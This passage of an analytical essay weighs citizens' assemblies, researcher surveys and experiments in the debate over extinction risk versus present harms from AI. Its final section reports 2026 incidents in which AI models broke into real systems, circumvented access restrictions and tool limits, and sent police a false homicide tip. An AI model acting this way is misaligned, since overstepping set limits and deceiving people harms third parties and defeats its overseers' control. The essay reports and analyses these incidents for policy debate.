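AI companies had already tried asking the public. OpenAI funded pilot projects under the name "Democratic Inputs to AI". Anthropic worked with a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, to ask roughly 1,000 Americans which principles its model Claude should follow. Participants voted on statements such as "AI should be interesting" and could add their own, one of which was that AI should not spread Marxist ideas. Anthropic then used the results to adjust a version of Claude, which seemed to reduce the model's biases in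 standard tests.

Stilgoe welcomed these experiments but thought they were about "design, not regulation". The companies hoped to find a consensus on values that they could align their systems with, and he replied that politics is rarely so neat. In Anthropic's exercise, for example, participants could help decide how a chatbot should talk, but not whether the company should build a more powerful one. Later exercises have had a similar focus. In Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance*, a former Meta employee describes a programme with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab that grew into a cross-industry effort that asks people around the world how companies should design AI.

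A citizens' assembly would put the wider questions to the public. Organisers usually invite people at random, then draw a group from those who accept so that its mix of ages, backgrounds and education resembles the population's. The members hear evidence, question the witnesses, discuss the issue in small groups and agree on recommendations. Supporters think that a random group brings together knowledge that no panel of specialists would have. They also think that it may avoid some of the polarisation of ordinary politics, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* explains.

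The usual objection is that the public knows too little, and arguments about vaccines and nuclear power give it some weight. It applies much more to an opinion poll than to an assembly, whose members spend days learning about the subject before they decide anything. The AI & Democracy Foundation's *AI is a complex, technical policy area. Shouldn't experts make the decisions?* (2026) cites Sciencewise, a publicly funded British body, as evidence that random groups can reach good decisions even on highly technical matters.

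I would put the difficulty elsewhere.

An assembly's members depend on the witnesses and on the question the organisers set. An assembly on "How should Britain reduce the risk of extinction from AI?" would produce different recommendations from one on "What should Britain use AI for?", so the organisers' framing would still shape the outcome. Stilgoe would also have to accept the result if the members heard all sides and decided that the risk of extinction should come first.

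Speed is a harder problem, because an assembly takes months and nobody could convene one while a dangerous model was loose. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that assemblies are badly suited to working out what went wrong in a technical incident. For emergencies, it suggests that citizens help set limits in advance, so that officials know what they may do. Members might agree that a minister could order a data centre to shut down for 48 hours but would need Parliament's approval to extend the order. Such limits would not go out of date with each new model.

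Citizens' assemblies normally only have the power to recommend, and a government can ignore their recommendations. Those recommendations can still matter. In 2017, Ireland's assembly proposed loosening the country's near-total ban on abortion, and voters agreed in a referendum the next year. Paris has gone further with a permanent assembly. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Claudia Chwalisz examines how the Paris assembly's collaborative drafting process helps turn recommendations into action.

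Making the recommendations binding would give power to a randomly chosen group that voters cannot remove if it decides badly. A British assembly would also have little power over companies in California, except through the conditions on which they do business in Britain. The most realistic role for an assembly is probably to advise an elected government that has promised in advance to respond publicly to each recommendation. That is less than some campaigners want, but it would give citizens more influence than they had at Bletchley.

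### Two announcements on 30 November 2026

Three years after Bletchley, another British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and said its future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". Britain will use its G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Burnham wants the compact to ensure that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers report risks and incidents, independent experts can check their work, and the public can be confident AI is a force for good.

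Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days earlier and planned to speak to Sam Altman, the same three men Sunak met in May 2023. The repetition supports Stilgoe's critique, although it would be odd for a prime minister not to ask them what they were seeing in their own research. But Burnham also had a briefing from the AI Security Institute, the government's own testing body, which began as the AI Safety Institute around the time of Bletchley. Concern about extreme risks had led the state to build its own expertise, which makes it less dependent on the companies.

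Burnham's view of who should decide about AI is much closer to Stilgoe's than to Schmidt's, but his four aims give the public a modest part. Developers would tell people about the risks, and people would have reason to feel confident, but nobody would ask them whether they wanted self-improving AI at all.

On the same day, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, described it as the sequel to a September essay calling for a slowdown. Amodei wrote that the risks depend heavily on the people who build AI and "the societies that govern it". On the forum LessWrong, StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, highlighted the announcement that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least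 six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Stilgoe's 2017 remarks gave little reason to expect a company to slow itself down for safety, as Anthropic did. But Anthropic itself set the standard, judged that it had not yet met it and chose how long to wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the essay a step in the right direction, but he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so they doubted one country could manage it alone. They wanted a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt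 to negotiate an international slowdown.

Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise may be sincere, but it leaves the judgement to a company that makes its money from AI.

Amodei does not want to leave everything to companies, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, goes through his five principles for legislation, which include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside the companies with access similar to that of employees. Another is a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Such a law would transfer a large decision from Anthropic to a legislature. Engineers could advise on how to measure the speed,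 but choosing the limit would involve weighing earlier medical advances against the risk of losing control, and a citizens' assembly could reasonably do that.

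## What surveys, experiments and recent incidents show

Researchers have directly tested two of Stilgoe's complaints. One is that a few powerful people have made extinction look like the main worry about AI. The other, the distraction claim, is that the focus on extinction draws attention away from present harms.

### What worries AI researchers most

Stilgoe helped run the survey most relevant to the complaint about powerful voices. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people chosen at random from a list of 165,226 who had posted AI papers to an online repository since 2020. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, 7,595 people started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The team analysed 4,260 responses. About three-quarters of these respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the most common countries of work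 were the United States, Britain and China.

The most revealing question was the open-ended "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team received 3,718 answers and sorted them by hand into about 50 categories. An answer that mentioned several things could go into up to three categories.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
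| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |
| Lack of public participation | 0.1% |

The team sees the figure for existential risk as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on "long-term, speculative risks". The figure shows that few researchers in the sample put extinction first. When the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the May 2023 statement, they were therefore not expressing the typical researcher's main worry. This is good evidence for Stilgoe's view that a handful of people have set the terms of the debate.

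Researchers' answers about their main worry are weak evidence of how dangerous they think AI is. Few homeowners would name fire as their main worry, because the roof leaks and the heating is expensive, but most of them insure against it. Similarly, a researcher who gives AI a 5% chance of killing everyone might still name misinformation as their main worry, because they are almost certain that AI will spread it.

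The 3% also depends on how the team defined its categories. "Alignment and control", "advanced AI", "safety" and "disempowerment" were separate from existential risk, and adding all four to it gives 12%. That is a maximum, because one answer could count under several categories. It also includes some answers that had little to do with extinction. One person in the alignment category worried about "increasingly high-stakes decisions" made with systems that might not share our interests, which could apply to AI used in a hospital. On the other hand, the team might have counted a fear of terrorists with an engineered virus under malicious use, which is not part of the 12%.

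Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, accepts part of this. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam writes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future systems. But even the most generous count, 12%, is a small minority, so the finding about researchers' main worry still holds.

That minority may have grown since 2024, because AI systems have improved a great deal and researchers' main worry depends partly on where they think the technology is going. About half of the respondents (51%) thought AGI was inevitable. Of these, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not think it was inevitable. The second group was much more likely to name hype (10% against 2%).

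The survey is awkward for Stilgoe too, because only 0.1% of answers, or about four people, named the lack of public involvement in governing AI as the greatest worry. If a low score shows that extinction is a marginal concern, it shows the same about the concern closest to his own work. It is more sensible to conclude that asking people for their single greatest worry is a poor way to measure the importance of either.

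Other answers were more encouraging for Stilgoe. Two-thirds of the researchers agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects, and a majority thought industry had too much say over research priorities. The researchers' top three concerns from a list of possible harms were disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime. The British public was far less convinced of AI's benefits, but it had the same top three in a 2023 survey, which makes it harder to dismiss public worries as ignorance.

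But the team's first report, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), found that researchers wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream". They were more willing to hear from people about how AI is used than about what to build, which is the question Stilgoe cares about most.

### Asking for probabilities instead

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. About 38% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance.

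Each respondent also answered one of three more direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answers were 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Most respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave the worst outcomes at least a 5% chance.

The two surveys produced similar results where they asked about similar things, though they otherwise appear to conflict. Grace and colleagues also gave about half of their respondents a list of eleven possible problems and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. False information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion followed at 79%, and 71% said the same about worsening inequality. A catastrophe caused by a powerful system with the wrong goals came seventh.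 The researchers who collectively gave extinction or something like it a 5% chance also put misinformation at the top of the list, much as the UCL respondents did a few months later.

O'Donovan and colleagues nevertheless object to the earlier survey's design. They point out that an organisation focused on existential risk ran it, and they say it treated AI researchers as if their expertise let them foresee the future. They argue that asking for a probability hides scientists' uncertainty and differences of opinion, and leaves no room for other ways of describing the problem. These objections apply Stilgoe's argument about framing to survey design.

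Katja Grace, who led the survey, had already answered many such criticisms in *FAQ* (Grace, 2025). She explains that the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", that respondents were paid, and that about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. People who disliked questions about extinction therefore can't have dropped out in large numbers on seeing them. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so committed campaigners did not create the result.

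That last point is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it raises another problem. If people who can hardly remember thinking about a subject give much the same number as those who have studied it, expertise has little influence on the number.

Grace also compares the surveys' response rates, giving 4% for UCL's and 15% for the 2023 survey. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 4% counts only responses that the UCL team analysed, while the 15% counts everyone who answered anything. Counting everyone who started gives roughly 8% against 15%, and counting only those who finished gives 5% against 14%. The 2023 survey still did better on both measures, and its researchers made more effort to check whether non-respondents differed from respondents. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents probably selected themselves to some degree.

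The better reason to doubt the 5% is that answers to such questions are unstable. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The two ideas are nearly identical, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

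An experiment by Karger and colleagues, which Grace discusses, produced an even larger gap. They gave one group examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower. Such a reduction would take 5% to about 1 in 10 million, the limit that Price borrowed from aviation. Grace replies that the effect has been found only once, and that someone who meant a minuscule chance would surely have written 0 or 1 rather than 5. The reply is reasonable, but the true figure remains very uncertain.

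Grace makes fairly modest claims for the forecasts, describing them as "rough estimates" that suggest the danger needs serious investigation. They combine extinction with other outcomes in which people permanently lose control. They are mainly useful for disproving the idea that nobody who works on AI takes the danger seriously, which they do even if the right number is nowhere near 5%. Stilgoe's team found that most researchers are mainly concerned with other things, which is compatible with this.

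Opinion has probably moved since both surveys. In 2023, 35% of respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions and samples differ, so the size of the change is unclear. But the 3% figure comes from answers given in the summer of 2024 and may not reflect researchers' views today.

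### The effect on readers

The distraction claim is harder to test, because attention can mean what individuals worry about or what institutions do. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on individuals in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people in May, half of them British, and 4,800 Americans in June.

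The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about immediate harms such as bias, and a third read about benefits. The control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how serious each would be. ChatGPT had rewritten the real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not distort the results.

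Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. Their ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in February and by a smaller amount in June that could have been chance. If the distraction claim were right about individuals, their ratings of immediate harms should have fallen.

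One result suggested distraction. In May, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The larger June experiment repeated the question and found a small increase of 0.11 points, indistinguishable from zero. A real effect of the size seen in May would probably have shown up again, so Hoes and Gilardi are justified in finding no consistent evidence of distraction.

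The experiments are still limited, because reading five headlines in one sitting is a weak substitute for months of news coverage. The rating scales also let people report more worry about everything at once, whereas putting one story on a newspaper's front page means leaving another off.

Public opinion has also changed since the June 2024 experiment, in which people rated AI as much less likely to cause existential harm than immediate harm. By September 2026, a majority of Americans saw a risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to a poll described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Such widespread alarm might affect people's other worries differently than a few headlines do. Even so, the best available experiments count against the claim that frightening people about extinction makes them indifferent to bias or job losses,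 and anyone who makes that claim now needs evidence for it.

### The effect on governments and funders

Stilgoe's complaint is mostly about institutions, which the experiments did not measure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on policy agendas, funding and regulation. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented. For example, officials could overlook unfair welfare software even while voters remained angry about it.

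Present harms seem to have stayed on the American agenda in 2023 despite the talk of extinction. At the end of October, five months after the extinction statement, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities. Over the summer and autumn, members of Congress had introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference.

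Funding for work on AI's present harms also continued. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the same group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. On 1 November, as the Bletchley summit opened, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were also more common after the spring of 2023 than before it.

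These facts show that support for work on present harms didn't collapse, but they don't rule out some distraction. ChatGPT had made all AI issues more prominent, so attention to present harms might have grown even faster without talk of extinction. Foundations also plan their grants months ahead, so 2023 is rather early to look for an effect. A better test would track the staff and budgets that governments assign to bias, labour and privacy over several years, and compare countries that did and did not adopt the language of extinction.

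Britain is the most plausible case of distraction, because the government's first plan for the Bletchley summit concentrated on existential risk and biosecurity. But *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The committee listed cyber attacks, terrorist content and disinformation among the near-term dangers, and did not rule out catastrophe.

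The same article adds that the debate about extinction and the usual list of immediate harms may both fail to describe the situation of people in poorer countries. It gives the example of Kenya, which had damaging misinformation campaigns before large language models existed. A government could therefore turn its attention from extinction to present harms and still neglect many of the people who suffer them.

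### Loss of control in 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its most powerful models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The company had switched off the models' usual safeguards to see what they could do. In a statement quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, Anthropic attributed the break-ins partly to the models' "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".

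Milder cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone matching a description. Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports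 that the company then cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

It is therefore no longer fair to call the whole subject of losing control of AI "speculative". Systems in use today sometimes work around the limits people set for them, and they have done so on other people's websites. Extinction is a much larger claim. It would require systems that can keep acting against human wishes after people notice and try to stop them, and that can do enough damage to kill everyone. Nothing in the October cases comes close to this. Claude was working on tasks that people had given it, and Anthropic was able to cut off its access. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The incidents make this forecast more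 credible but do not show that it is right. They also fit badly into a debate that sets present harms against future ones, since a false tip to the police about a killing is both a present harm and a small failure of control.
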